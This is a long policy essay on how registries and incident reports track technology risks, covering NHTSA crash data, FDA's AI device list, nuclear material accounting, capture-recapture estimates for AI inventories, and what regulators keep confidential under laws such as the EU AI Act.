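Raw counts of crash reports can easily mislead. NHTSA's estimates, for example, don't show whether automated driving systems or driver assistance is safer. The agency expects about 5,400 reports a year of crashes involving automated driving systems and 3,700 involving driver assistance, although far more cars have driver assistance. But the first figure includes about 2,600 minor crashes of a kind that makers of driver assistance don't have to report. Without those, automated driving would have about 2,800 reports,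 fewer than driver assistance.

The counts also depend on what companies find out. A robotaxi company watches its own fleet, while a carmaker may learn about a crash from a customer's lawsuit or a news story, or not at all. Under the order, a report from any of these sources is notice, even if the company has not verified the facts. A carmaker whose vehicles automatically send it crash data will therefore tend to report more crashes than a rival whose cars are equally safe but don't send data.

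Some commenters on the order in 2026 wanted NHTSA to collect mileage. The agency refused because it uses the reports as an early warning of defects and did not design them for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It can ask for mileage when it opens an investigation. This is reasonable for an investigator, who may need only two or three detailed reports to suspect a braking fault, but less satisfactory for a city that wants to compare crash rates before deciding whether to welcome robotaxis.

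The agency's concern about the burden also applies less to fleets than to private cars. A robotaxi company knows how far its cars drove, and reporting this once a month would take little time compared with the two hours that NHTSA allows for each crash report. A carmaker, by contrast, may be unable to tell how many miles its customers drove with driver assistance on.

The order provides little information on autonomy. The public data separates automated driving from level 2 assistance, but NHTSA asks for an automated system's specific level only in follow-up investigations. Under earlier versions of the order, NHTSA found that some companies had reported driver assistance as automated driving, and others the reverse. These companies were classifying their own products on the best-known autonomy scale. A hospital or water company classifying a product it had bought, on a less familiar scale,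 would probably make more mistakes.

NHTSA publishes the reports every month with personal details and some business information removed. It searches police reports, news stories and consumer complaints for crashes that companies did not report, but in 2026 it rejected calls for further verification, partly because checking each report would delay its release. NHTSA expects that companies will update 9% of the urgent reports on driver assistance and 4% of those on automated driving. An update may add facts that emerged later, so these percentages are not error rates. Early reports are useful even when some details are wrong, provided readers can see which version they have.

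### California's reports of human takeovers

In the mid-2010s, California's Department of Motor Vehicles began collecting annual reports from companies testing automated cars on the state's roads. The companies had to report the miles they drove and the number of "disengagements", in which the automated system stopped driving or the test driver took over. Unlike the federal reports, these included the mileage needed to calculate a rate, but what they counted was much less clear.

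Damage or an injury gives some evidence of a crash, but whether a takeover counted could depend on the company's opinion. Under the state's definition, a takeover counted if the technology had failed or if safe operation required the driver to take control. Drivers often take over because they are nervous, so the company had to decide afterwards whether the takeover had been necessary.

Suppose two companies each test self-driving cars for 100,000 miles, and the test drivers at each company take control 200 times. The first company reports all 200 takeovers, or one per 500 miles. The second replays the events in a simulator, concludes that the car would have coped in 190 of them, and reports the other 10, or one per 10,000 miles. The second company looks 20 times as good, and it may sincerely believe that its method is more accurate. A company that expects newspapers to rank it by these figures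 also has a reason to tell its drivers to intervene later, which is bad for safety.

### AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) maintains a public list of AI-enabled medical devices that it has authorised for sale. Manufacturers apply for authorisation, and the agency compiles the list from the applications it grants. Each entry gives the decision date, submission number, device, company, medical specialty panel and product code, and links to the agency's public record of the decision.

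By October 2026 the list had 1,614 entries, including a record 335 authorised in 2025. In *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Alshahrani (2026) merged entries for different versions of the same product, which left 1,195 devices. A count of entries therefore overstates the number of products by about a third. Radiology accounts for 76% of entries. About a quarter of all entries are for imaging equipment with built-in AI functions, such as ultrasound machines and CT scanners. Alshahrani points out that these functions may be less visible to users than separate software.

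The United States and Australia count AI-enabled medical devices differently. An entry on the American list stands for one regulatory decision, while an Australian entry can cover several models of a device. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* (Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe, 2026) found 1,357 entries on the American list in January 2026 and 125 on Australia's. Merging repeated listings reduced the totals to 1,063 and 123, so the American list went from nearly eleven times as long as Australia's to less than nine times as long.

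The list is also incomplete, as FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* acknowledges. The agency finds devices mainly by searching for AI-related terms in the public summaries of its decisions and in device classifications. The search could easily miss a device that its manufacturer describes as "automated analysis." Australia's regulator also uses keywords, but has added manufacturers' own declarations for devices since March 2025. A tick-box on the application form would be more reliable than a keyword search and take a few seconds to fill in.

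A larger gap comes from the law. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA has no authority over software for hospital administration, or over some software that recommends treatments to doctors and lets them review the reasons. Yet 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, and the fastest-growing uses were billing and scheduling, both administrative, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), a brief from ASTP, the US health department's technology office. A scheduling model that gives some patients later appointments can affect their health without FDA review.

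For the devices it does include, the list records permission to sell, but not which hospitals bought a device, how many patients it assessed or whether doctors soon stopped using it. Researchers have to look for that information elsewhere, for example in insurance claims. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined the claims of about 16 million American adults for AI services with their own billing codes. It found 14,133 uses between 2018 and 2023, involving 8,272 patients, or about one in 1,900 of those adults. Three-quarters of the uses were of one service, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan.

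Claims data is also incomplete. It leaves out AI inside scanners and software that a hospital runs without billing for it separately, so actual use must be higher, perhaps much higher. Still, the study shows that the list is a poor guide to use. Counting its entries would not reveal that one service made up most of the paid use in this population. The claims also show that use grew from 335 services in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023, which no count of authorisations could measure.

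The list has no column for autonomy either. Readers have to open individual records to tell devices that highlight a spot for a radiologist from those that give a result without a specialist. An entry also doesn't show that a device improves patients' health. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications and found only three listed devices with studies of outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. The search could not include companies' unpublished studies, so three is probably too low, but a hospital choosing a device can't see those studies either.

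US policy may move towards recording what happens to AI medical devices after sale. Congress has told the FDA to report whether it needs new legal powers to monitor AI devices in use, and in August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on regulating generative AI devices, including monitoring them after they reach the market. The agency has also said it will look for ways to tag devices that contain large language models or similar systems. The tags would help hospitals see what they are buying, but a regulator would still need hospitals to report what they use.

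### The three systems compared

| | DORA register | US crash reports | FDA device list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One contract for a technology service | One crash | One authorisation to sell |
| Denominator | No volume of work | No miles driven | No patients or scans |
| Autonomy | Not recorded | Two broad categories | Not recorded |
| Public access | Only the names of designated suppliers | Monthly data with redactions | Whole list |
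| Errors | Few registers passed every check in the 2024 trial | Some companies confused the two categories; no overall rate | Keyword search misses devices; no overall rate |

The last row does not show which system is most accurate, because a regulator that tests its data will often look worse at first than one that doesn't. Financial supervisors ran automated checks on every register in the trial and published the results, including the failures. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the other two systems.

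### Lessons for electricity and water

DORA's register is the best starting point for utilities because it lists functions and links each one to its suppliers. A water company could list treatment, pumping and leak detection, and name the supplier behind each. The form would also need to record whether the service uses AI, which model it depends on, and any system the company built itself. The regulator would need the power to question suppliers that many utilities share, since a small waterworks can't vouch for a software company's security.

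A utility regulator could borrow the crash order's use of triggers that leave little room for opinion. Deaths, hospital visits and opened air bags are easier to agree on than "serious incidents". For a waterworks, the trigger might be a chlorine level outside the legal range while AI was controlling the dose. The 30-second window would have to change, because badly treated water can take hours to reach a tap. The regulator would have to set a window for each function that is long enough for the effects of a mistake to appear.

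Utilities could supply the missing denominator for incident rates more easily than carmakers can. Their control systems log how many hours the AI was in charge, and a utility could report this total once a year in its registry entry without adding anything to its incident reports. If two waterworks each had one dosing incident in a year, but the AI ran for 8,000 hours at the first and 400 at the second, the hourly incident rate would be 20 times as high at the second. However, one incident at each is far too little evidence to conclude that the second is more dangerous.

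This will be a common problem because serious failures at utilities are rare. Car crashes are frequent enough to fill a database, but a waterworks may go ten years without a dangerous fault. Regulators would have to combine the records of every site that uses the same product. Sixty waterworks running the same dosing software for 8,000 hours each would provide 480,000 hours of experience in a year. To match the records, regulators would need each site to include the product's number in its entry. The FDA's submission numbers could serve as a model if the regulator also linked successive versions of a product.

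Takeovers, in which an operator switches a system to manual control, are more frequent than accidents and could give an earlier warning, but only if utilities count them in the same way. A regulator could require utilities to log every takeover that lasts more than a minute and to give the reason in a separate field. The log would include takeovers caused by a nervous operator, a planned drill or a failed sensor, and readers could separate them later. The company would still choose which reason to give, but it could no longer leave the takeover out.

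## Checking reports against independent counts, as nuclear accounting does

A waterworks may log every takeover, but there is no independent record to check the log against. The EPA's cross-checks of toxic release reports have the same weakness, because the plant writes both of the reports being compared. A government that wanted a nuclear bomb might declare less plutonium than it has, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear programmes, also takes its own measurements.

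### How the nuclear accounts work

The basic rules are in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), a template for agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, usually called INFCIRC/153 after its document number. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the agency verifies them. The aim is to detect the diversion of a significant amount in good time, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection.

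Nuclear accounting divides sites into material balance areas. An area can be a storeroom, a workshop or a whole plant, as long as staff can measure everything that crosses its boundary and, when necessary, everything inside it. A state may ask for a separate area around a process step that involves commercial secrets.

After an initial declaration of all its material, the state sends three kinds of report:

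- An inventory change report lists the batches that entered or left an area. It is due within 30 days of the end of the month.
- A material balance report compares the books with what staff found when they measured the stock. It is due within 30 days of the stocktake.
- A special report is due without delay if the state thinks it may have lost more than an agreed amount, or if a container or barrier has changed so that someone could have removed material.

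The stocktake is called a physical inventory. Fuel assemblies are easy, because staff can count them and check their identification. The term for this in the IAEA's safeguards glossary is "item form". Powders, liquids and gases are in "bulk form", and staff have to measure them.

Inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's records, watch staff take samples, obtain duplicates, check the instruments and make their own measurements. They give at least 24 hours' notice of routine visits to the most sensitive plants and a week's notice elsewhere, though they may make some visits unannounced. They can also seal containers, and a broken seal is a sign that someone may have opened the container since their last visit.

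### Material unaccounted for

The UK government's *Draft Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2018) define material unaccounted for (MUF) as the difference between an area's physical inventory and its book inventory. As a formula:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a storage facility starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 45 kg. According to its records, 105 kg should be left. Staff measure 104.2 kg, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 0.8 kg.

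The 0.8 kg gap may come from measurement error rather than theft, because all four figures are measurements and each is slightly wrong. If the standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is 0.5% of each figure, the four errors are about 0.50, 0.25, 0.23 and 0.52 kg. Independent errors partly cancel out, so their combined size is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.8 kg. A gap at least this large would then appear about one year in three with nothing missing. If the combined error were only 0.1 kg, the same gap would be alarming. For this reason, INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to state the limits of accuracy alongside each MUF.

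A plant that isn't losing material should find more than its books predict about half the time. If it finds less year after year, so that its material unaccounted for (MUF) stays positive, the cause may be theft, a leak or a badly calibrated scale. It may also be hold-up, which is material that stays in pipes, filters and other equipment when the plant shuts down.

### Why accounting is not enough at a large plant

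The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium is 8 kg, roughly enough for one bomb. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1% measurement uncertainty means a standard error of 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) gives the same ratio for Japan's Rokkasho plant.

Suppose inspectors at the 8,000 kg plant accept a false alarm one year in twenty. They must then ignore any shortfall below 1.645 standard errors, or 132 kg. If someone stole 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5% to about 6%. Inspectors would have a 95% chance of noticing only if the thief took at least twice the threshold, about 263 kg. Marvin Miller of MIT made this calculation for Rokkasho in 1990 and got 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities.

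Better instruments would help, but halving the uncertainty would still leave a standard error of 40 kg. More frequent stocktaking would help more. If staff took stock every month, only about 670 kg would pass through between counts, and inspectors could expect to notice a loss of about 22 kg. That is still nearly three significant quantities, and staff would have to clear as much material as possible out of the equipment for each count.

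INFCIRC/153 therefore adds containment and surveillance. Walls and sealed containers limit the ways material can leave, and cameras or other instruments monitor the exits. Footage of someone carrying a flask out of an emergency door is evidence of a removal even if the missing amount falls within the 1% measurement uncertainty. If the seals on a store are intact, inspectors have less to remeasure.

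Settling a doubt about hold-up by measurement alone can be expensive. Lyman describes a Japanese fuel factory where the MUF had reached about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994. The operator thought the material was stuck in its equipment, but its method for measuring hold-up had an uncertainty of about 15%, or about 10 kg. The IAEA therefore couldn't rule out that enough plutonium for a bomb was missing. The operator spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and announced in 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg.

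### The leak at THORP

In 2005, nuclear accounting revealed a large loss that safety instruments had not detected at THORP, a plant at Sellafield in north-west England. THORP dissolved spent fuel in nitric acid to recover the uranium and plutonium. The liquid passed through tanks that hung from the ceiling so that staff could weigh them. Because the tanks lacked proper restraints, they moved during use, and after 11 years a feed pipe cracked.

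The leak may have begun in July 2004, according to Nuclear Engineering International's account of the operator's inquiry, and it became much worse on 15 January 2005. About 83,000 litres leaked onto the floor of a sealed cell. Livens and Bodel, in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, estimate that the liquid contained 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium. Lyman gives 19 tonnes and 190 kg. On either estimate, the liquid held at least 20 significant quantities of plutonium.

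A gauge in the cell's sump should have detected the leak within days, but its float was stuck. The gauge had also been in "low" alarm 85% of the time since 2000, and staff had come to accept it. In August 2004 a sample from the sump contained 50 grams of uranium per litre, which only a serious leak could explain. A computer link was down, so the laboratory faxed the result, and nobody entered it into the system until the leak was discovered.

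Meanwhile, the plant's safeguards staff were calculating the shipper-receiver difference, which compares the amount of nuclear material that was supposed to be in the customers' fuel with the amount the plant measured. The difference normally stayed within 0.45% either way. For a batch of fuel processed in July and August 2004, it was 0.59%, which caused no concern. On 17 March 2005, the figure for the next batch was 3%. An independent check confirmed it, but staff suspected an error in the complicated calculations, and the plant kept running. In mid-April, the final figures for the first and third batches were 3.9% and 9%.

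Safeguards staff then asked for a camera inspection over the weekend. Operations managers, who didn't know the reason, postponed it. The plant shut down on 19 April, and the camera showed the liquid the next day. All the staff the inquiry interviewed had believed that a loss this large had to be a paperwork error.

Nobody was hurt and nothing escaped from the cell. The operator paid a £500,000 fine and waited 20 months for permission to restart the plant.

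The accounts worked because they did not depend on the gauge or the sump samples, but they were very slow. Livens and Bodel note that the calculations could take over a month after each batch and were not designed to monitor the plant. The IAEA's goals allow one to three months for detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, depending on its form, and this leak lasted at least eight months. The last month of delay occurred mainly because staff had an innocent explanation for a correct warning and no deadline for testing that explanation.

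A gap can be hard to explain even when everyone accepts that it is real. In January 2003 Japan admitted that its Tokai reprocessing plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than it was supposed to have received since 1977. A few months later the government cut the figure to 59 kg, attributing 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to the discarded metal casings of the fuel. Lyman doubted that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, since plutonium in waste is hard to measure.

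### Why AI has no material balance

Nuclear accounting works because plutonium can't be in two places at once. If a kilogram leaves one building, it must be in another building, in the waste or missing. An AI model can be copied while the original stays on the supplier's server, so a hospital can install one triage program on three wards or thirty without reducing the supplier's stock. An AI registry therefore has no expected number of copies to check a count against, like the 105 kg in the plutonium store's books, and can't calculate a true MUF (material unaccounted for).

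A registry can still check its totals against reported changes. If it listed 60 systems at a utility in January, and the utility then reported 15 new ones and retired 5, the registry should list 70 in December. A total of 68 would mean that two entries were missing. But this check can't detect a system that the utility never reported. The IAEA has a milder version of this problem. It can measure what is in a declared plant, but its head of safeguards has conceded that it can't be sure of finding every secret one.

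The shipper-receiver difference carries over better, because it needs only two parties that record the same transfer. The hypothetical electricity operator reports 50,000 dispatch adjustments a month, 40,000 of them made through its AI system. Suppose the owners of the power stations and batteries that receive these adjustments also log them. If the owners' logs add up to 53,000, the operator has to explain the 3,000 difference. But the owners can't tell whether the AI or a human controller sent an instruction, so the claim that AI makes 80% of the adjustments would still depend on the operator's own log.

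### Records that other people keep

For most facts about AI, a registry would have to rely on records created for another purpose. Reconciliation means comparing those records with the registry and explaining the differences.

| Record | What it can add | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' contracts | Customers that never filed | Systems built in-house; whether anyone uses the product |
| Usage logs of model and cloud companies | Whether a system is active, and how heavily | The task it performs; AI on the deployer's own computers |
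| Public procurement data | Dates, prices and buyers | AI that arrives in a free update; private buyers |
| Privacy notices | Systems that handle personal data | Systems that handle none, such as pump controls |

Suppliers' records are most useful when deployers don't know which of their products contain AI. The FBI told the US Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) that commercial products may contain AI that a buyer can't verify without technical details it doesn't usually get. An agency in that position could unknowingly leave a system out of its inventory. A privacy notice is less independent than a supplier's record because the deployer writes it, but it often comes from a different office under a different law, so the same mistake is less likely to affect both the notice and the inventory.

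Procurement data would be easier to use if the US inventory still recorded contract numbers, because a contract number identifies a single purchase, while a large software company's name could match hundreds.

Researchers can also look for signs of language models in the text of government documents, as *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) does. According to the study, procurement records and inventories are more reliable and detailed, but they are better evidence of which models an agency has licensed than of whether its staff routinely write with them.

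A difference between two records may have an innocent explanation. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that the bureau's chief AI officer mentioned 139 approved use cases in August 2026, while the inventory it had published in January listed 50. The FBI replied that the next annual inventory would include the additional approvals. Approvals since January may account for all 89 additional use cases, or the January inventory may already have been incomplete. The date of each approval would make it possible to check, but the FBI has not published the dates.

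### Matching three federal disclosure regimes

Emma Lurie and colleagues (2026) attempted a reconciliation of this kind in *Triangulating Across US Federal AI Transparency Regimes*, which Das and colleagues describe. They compared the federal AI inventory with two older kinds of disclosure, system-of-records notices and information collection requests. A system-of-records notice is a privacy notice that an agency publishes when it keeps files on people and retrieves them by name or number. An information collection request is an agency's application for approval to ask ten or more members of the public the same questions. Lurie and colleagues also matched the inventory's 2024 entries with those for 2025.

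An agency that used AI to screen grant applications could list the tool in its inventory, describe the database of applicants in a privacy notice, and cover the application form in a collection request. If the notice and the request mentioned automated screening but the inventory didn't list the tool, a researcher would have good reason to ask why.

Lurie and colleagues met three obstacles in matching privacy notices to inventory entries. The systems have no persistent identifiers, so a notice doesn't identify the corresponding entry. The records also divide systems up differently, so one notice could correctly match six entries if a single database serves six AI tools. And the inventory is annual, so a tool that an agency started using in February could have a privacy notice for most of a year before it appeared in the inventory.

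Missing identifiers make entries hard to match even within one source. To follow use cases from year to year, Das and colleagues first linked entries with the same identifier or title. They then scored the remaining pairs on the similarity of their titles, descriptions and offices, and checked the most promising ones by hand. This matched 1,332 entries between 2024 and 2025, leaving about 800 of the 2,133 entries for 2024 unmatched. They didn't assume that agencies had dropped those uses, because agencies could have renamed, merged or split them. Matching separate sources is probably harder, and Das and Guha found that registers covering the same country overlap only selectively.

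### An invented reconciliation

Suppose that a regulator asks AI suppliers to list every deployment of their products in a critical function, and asks deployers to do the same. Suppliers list 1,240 deployments and deployers list 1,010. The regulator matches 870 across the two lists. That leaves 370 that only suppliers listed and 140 that only deployers listed, so the two lists together contain 1,380 different deployments.

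The regulator's first job is to ask about the 510 deployments that didn't match. If only the supplier listed a deployment, the deployer may have forgotten to file, or may have bought the software and never installed it. If only the deployer listed one, it may have built the system itself or bought it through a reseller, so the supplier didn't know who the customer was. This comparison alone would give the regulator 370 specific cases to ask about.

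Comparing the two lists can also give a rough estimate of how many deployments are on neither. Biologists use the same method to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch is marked. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

Here, the suppliers' list plays the part of the marked fish. Deployers reported 870 of the 1,240 deployments on it, or about 70%. If they reported the same share of all deployments, their 1,010 entries are 70% of the total:

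Total ≈ 1,240 × 1,010 ÷ 870 ≈ 1,440

About 60 deployments would then be on neither list. Deployers' coverage would be about 70%, and suppliers' about 86%.

Chance alone would move this total by only about 20 either way, but matching errors can easily move it more. If 40 deployments that seem to be on only one list are actually on both under different names, there are 910 matches, the estimated total falls to about 1,376, and deployers' coverage rises to 73%. A regulator that missed such matches would therefore underestimate deployers' coverage.

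### When the two lists are not independent

The estimate assumes that deployments on one list are no more likely than the rest to be on the other, which is rarely true. A large contract involves invoices, meetings and project managers on both sides, so both parties will probably remember to report it. A free tool that one department recently started using may be on neither list. The overlap then consists mostly of large contracts, which makes both lists look more complete than they are.

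The regulator can see how much this matters by making the estimate separately for each group. In the invented country, the figures might be:

| | Suppliers' list | Deployers' list | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large contracts | 1,000 | 880 | 820 | 1,073 |
| Small or free tools | 240 | 130 | 50 | 624 |
| All | 1,240 | 1,010 | 870 | 1,697 |

The lists are the same as before, but the estimated total rises from 1,440 to about 1,700. The estimated share that deployers reported falls from 70% to 60%, and the number of deployments on neither list rises from about 60 to more than 300. Most of these are small tools, because deployers reported only about a fifth of all small tools. Even 1,700 could be too low, because within each group the more conspicuous deployments are still more likely to be on both lists.

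Dependence can also make the estimated total too high. If some deployers don't file because they assume the supplier has, the lists overlap less than they would by chance. No supplier could have listed systems built in-house, so the 70% applies to those systems only if deployers report them as reliably as the ones they buy. Deployers might report them more reliably, because their engineers know what they built, or less reliably, because they have no purchase contract to prompt them to file.

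A third list would help test for dependence, and the best one would come from inspectors, as in nuclear accounting. Suppose inspectors visit organisations chosen at random, look for AI themselves and find 200 deployments, of which 118 (59%) are on the deployers' list. The margin of error is about seven points either way, or more if some organisations are much better at filing than others. This result would fit the estimate of 60% much better than the original 70%. Inspectors would probably still miss AI hidden inside commercial software, which deployers tend to miss too, so the true coverage could well be lower than 59%.

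## Deciding what to publish and what to keep confidential

A regulator that compares suppliers' lists with deployers' lists has to read both in full but doesn't have to publish everything it reads. Operators and agencies want to keep part of a record confidential for four main reasons. Publication could help somebody attack a plant, give a competitor a trade secret, reveal something about a particular person, or help people evade a system that looks for fraud or crime.

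The strength of each reason for confidentiality depends on how much publication would add to what an attacker or competitor already knows. An attacker doesn't need a registry to know that an electricity operator balances a grid, but a registry could easily reveal which version of the software the operator runs. A supplier has little basis for keeping the name of its underlying model confidential if its own website mentions it.

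Personal data is harder to judge because readers can combine an entry with local knowledge. If a registry reported that a hospital's model had recommended detaining two patients in a small town last year, some residents could probably work out who they were.

For enforcement tools, it matters whether people could use the information to avoid detection. If a tax office disclosed that its fraud model checks only refunds above £5,000, cheats would claim £4,900. They would gain very little from learning that the model exists, which office runs it or how often it flags honest taxpayers. The risk of evasion therefore justifies withholding the £5,000 limit, but rarely the whole entry.

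### Trade secrets in toxic release reports

A plant that files with the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) can claim only the chemical's identity as a trade secret. Under eCFR's *Trade Secrecy Claims for Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Information* (1988), a plant making this claim files two versions of the form. The public version replaces the chemical's name with a generic class that describes its structure. Neighbours might still read, for example, that the plant released 4,000 pounds of a chlorinated solvent.

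When it files, the plant must justify its claim by answering six questions. It must explain how it protects the secret, who else knows it, whether a patent or publication links the company to the chemical, and what would affect the cost of identifying the chemical by analysing the product. The claim fails if competitors could readily identify the chemical that way, or if disclosure would not substantially harm the company.

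Few plants make trade secret claims. EPA's *Trade Secret Claims for Community Right-to-Know and Emergency Planning (Renewal)* counts 6 each for 2018 and 2019 and 13 for 2020, in a programme that covers more than 20,000 facilities. Having to give reasons in advance probably deters some plants. EPA explains that plants must also file the claim again every year, even if nothing has changed.

Fear of a challenge is a less likely explanation. Members of the public can petition EPA to disclose a chemical's name, but they have done so only twice, in 1989 and 1990. EPA carried out no complex review of a claim in the three years before its latest estimate, so a weak claim could survive for years.

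An AI registry could copy the short list of facts that may be kept secret and the requirement to justify secrecy claims in advance. It would also need to check a sample of claims itself, because outsiders seldom know enough to challenge one. EPA's *Chapter 6 EPCRA Section 322* (2022) notes that a plant can't claim trade secrecy in its notice of an emergency release. A registry could adopt a similar rule and publish a supplier's name after its product causes a serious accident.

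### Reading rooms for worst-case accidents

US plants that hold especially dangerous chemicals must file a risk management plan, which includes an estimate of how far the effects of an accident could reach beyond the site. In 1999 Congress restricted access to these estimates. It also ordered the government to assess how much posting them online would help criminals and how much public access would improve safety.

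EPA and DOJ's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000) reports that public access would give companies an incentive to reduce the risk of accidents, but an online database would increase the risk of deliberate releases. The government therefore put paper copies of the estimates in federal reading rooms. Visitors show photo identification and may read the estimates for up to ten plants a month anywhere in the country, plus any plant that could affect the area where they live or work. They may take handwritten notes but not photocopies.

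EPA's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* reports only 36 visits to the Washington reading room from 2022 to 2024, or 12 a year. None of the state and local agencies that EPA had contacted earlier had recorded any visits. EPA also runs an online tool that shows whether an address lies within the danger zone of any plant. It estimates that the tool receives 322 enquiries a year, which is very few for a whole country but about 27 times the number of visits to Washington. The tool gives residents the information most of them are likely to want without disclosing the underlying estimates.

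In 2024 EPA tried to base access on exposure to the danger, with a new rule that offered more information to people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant. The law firm Jones Day's *The Future of EPA's Risk Management Program May Be Found in History* (2025) argues that this limit doesn't fully address the concern about terrorism. An attacker could, for example, rent a room nearby. In March 2025 EPA announced that it was reconsidering the rule, which its administrator said made plants more vulnerable. OMB's agenda of planned regulations now includes amendments to the rule.

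EPA also took down a public website with data on nearly 12,000 chemical facilities. According to EHN's *EPA removes public access to chemical plant hazard data amid industry pressure*, industry groups had asked for its removal, citing security. The Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters (2025) replied that Congress and EPA had already decided to make this data public, and pointed out that the website had never contained the worst-case estimates. Although a searchable map is more convenient for an attacker than thousands of separate files, the security argument is much weaker for a list of chemical plants, many of which are visible from the road, than for an estimate of how many people each could harm.

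### Nuclear records that stay on site

The template for nuclear safeguards agreements, INFCIRC/153, requires the IAEA to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may share what it learns about a country only with its own governing board and the staff who need it. It may publish summarised information on nuclear material if the board decides to and the countries concerned agree. Its annual safeguards statement gives conclusions for groups of countries but not the amount of material unaccounted for at any one plant.

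The template also allows the agency to require only the minimum information it needs. A country can ask inspectors to examine especially sensitive design information on its own premises, where the documents must remain available in case inspectors want to see them again. In the United States, a plant that wants special handling for such information must explain its reasons in full to the nuclear regulator, the NRC.

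Regulators could inspect the most sensitive information, such as control-room settings, at the operator's site instead of collecting it in an AI registry. A central file of every utility's weak points would be an obvious target for hackers, and the regulator could also leak it. However, inspectors would have to travel and couldn't easily compare two operators' settings.

### The closed section of the EU database

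Article 49(4) of the AI Act places high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a secure, non-public section of the EU database. The European Commission's *Article 49* limits access to the Commission and designated national authorities. According to a recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, each national authority sees only its own country's section. If police forces in five countries bought the same faulty product, the Commission could discover this from the database, but the national regulators couldn't.

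These entries are also shorter than the public ones. The civil liberties group Statewatch's *Annex II* sets out the form, and comparing it with Article 49(4) shows what is missing. A provider does not have to file:

- a description of the data the system uses and how it works
- details or a copy of its certificate
- the declaration that it conforms to EU rules
- instructions for use

A police force that registers its use of a system leaves out the summaries of its fundamental rights and data protection impact assessments. A provider that decides a police system on the Act's list is not high-risk doesn't have to name the exemption it relies on.

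The public can't read this section anyway, so the need for secrecy doesn't fully explain these omissions. The shorter form limits what a hacker could steal, and a regulator can still ask for the documents. But the regulator has to choose which systems to ask about, and the missing facts would help it choose.

Article 49 doesn't require anyone to publish the number of systems in the closed section. Germany could publish a count fairly easily. Its implementing law, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), puts an independent chamber within the network regulator in charge of supervising many of these systems. The chamber must report to parliament every year and could include a count, though the clause on the report doesn't mention one.

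According to Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, the Commission will not establish the database until mid-to-late 2027, so there are no entries to count yet.

### National registers for infrastructure

Article 49(5) of the EU AI Act requires only that high-risk AI for critical infrastructure be "registered at national level" and doesn't specify whether the public may read the register. The European Commission tells providers of such systems for electricity, water, gas, heating, road traffic and digital infrastructure to contact their national authorities.

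Those authorities may not have a register. The Finnish government's *Pöytäkirja* (2025), the minutes of a working group, records that officials described Article 49 as open to interpretation. They asked whether Finland had to build a register or whether providers could send the information to the supervisory authorities instead. They also raised data protection and security classification. The group took the required fields from the Act's annex, but the annex describes its main list as the one for Article 49(1), which excludes infrastructure.

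The parts of Germany's implementing law that name the responsible authorities and set up a coordination centre and complaints office don't mention an infrastructure register. German politicians haven't settled the wider question of what to publish either. In January 2026 the governing parties, CDU/CSU and SPD (2026), proposed that a national strategy for critical infrastructure include considerations on transparency duties.

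No country appears to have opened a public register under Article 49(5). Governments still have time, since the high-risk rules for infrastructure don't apply until December 2027. A folder of forms at a ministry might satisfy Article 49(5), but it would hardly help find shared suppliers, especially ones that operate in several countries.

### What US agencies may withhold

The US inventory leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security systems. Agencies report everything else to the White House budget office and then publish what they can.

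An agency may withhold an AI use from the public for reasons such as the exemptions in freedom of information law. But OMB tells agencies to remove only the details they can't release and to publish the other fields. It also bars them from withholding an entry because the public never uses the system, or to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or embarrassment.

Agencies state on the form whether each use should be withheld, so the budget office can easily count the withheld uses. The guidance requires a public count only where an agency has waived a safeguard for a withheld use. A reader who finds 60 uses in an agency's inventory can't tell whether the agency withheld none or 40. Publishing the number of withheld uses would rarely help an attacker, and it would let Congress or a journalist ask why one agency withholds so much more than another.

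### The dispute over infrastructure

Recent attacks have strengthened the case for secrecy. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to Newsweek, the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure since at least October.

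Suppose a registry publishes the supplier and software version for 200 utilities, and hackers discover a flaw in version 4 of a dispatch program. Within seconds, they can find the 30 utilities that run that version. Without the list, they have to probe each network, which takes time and may set off an alarm.

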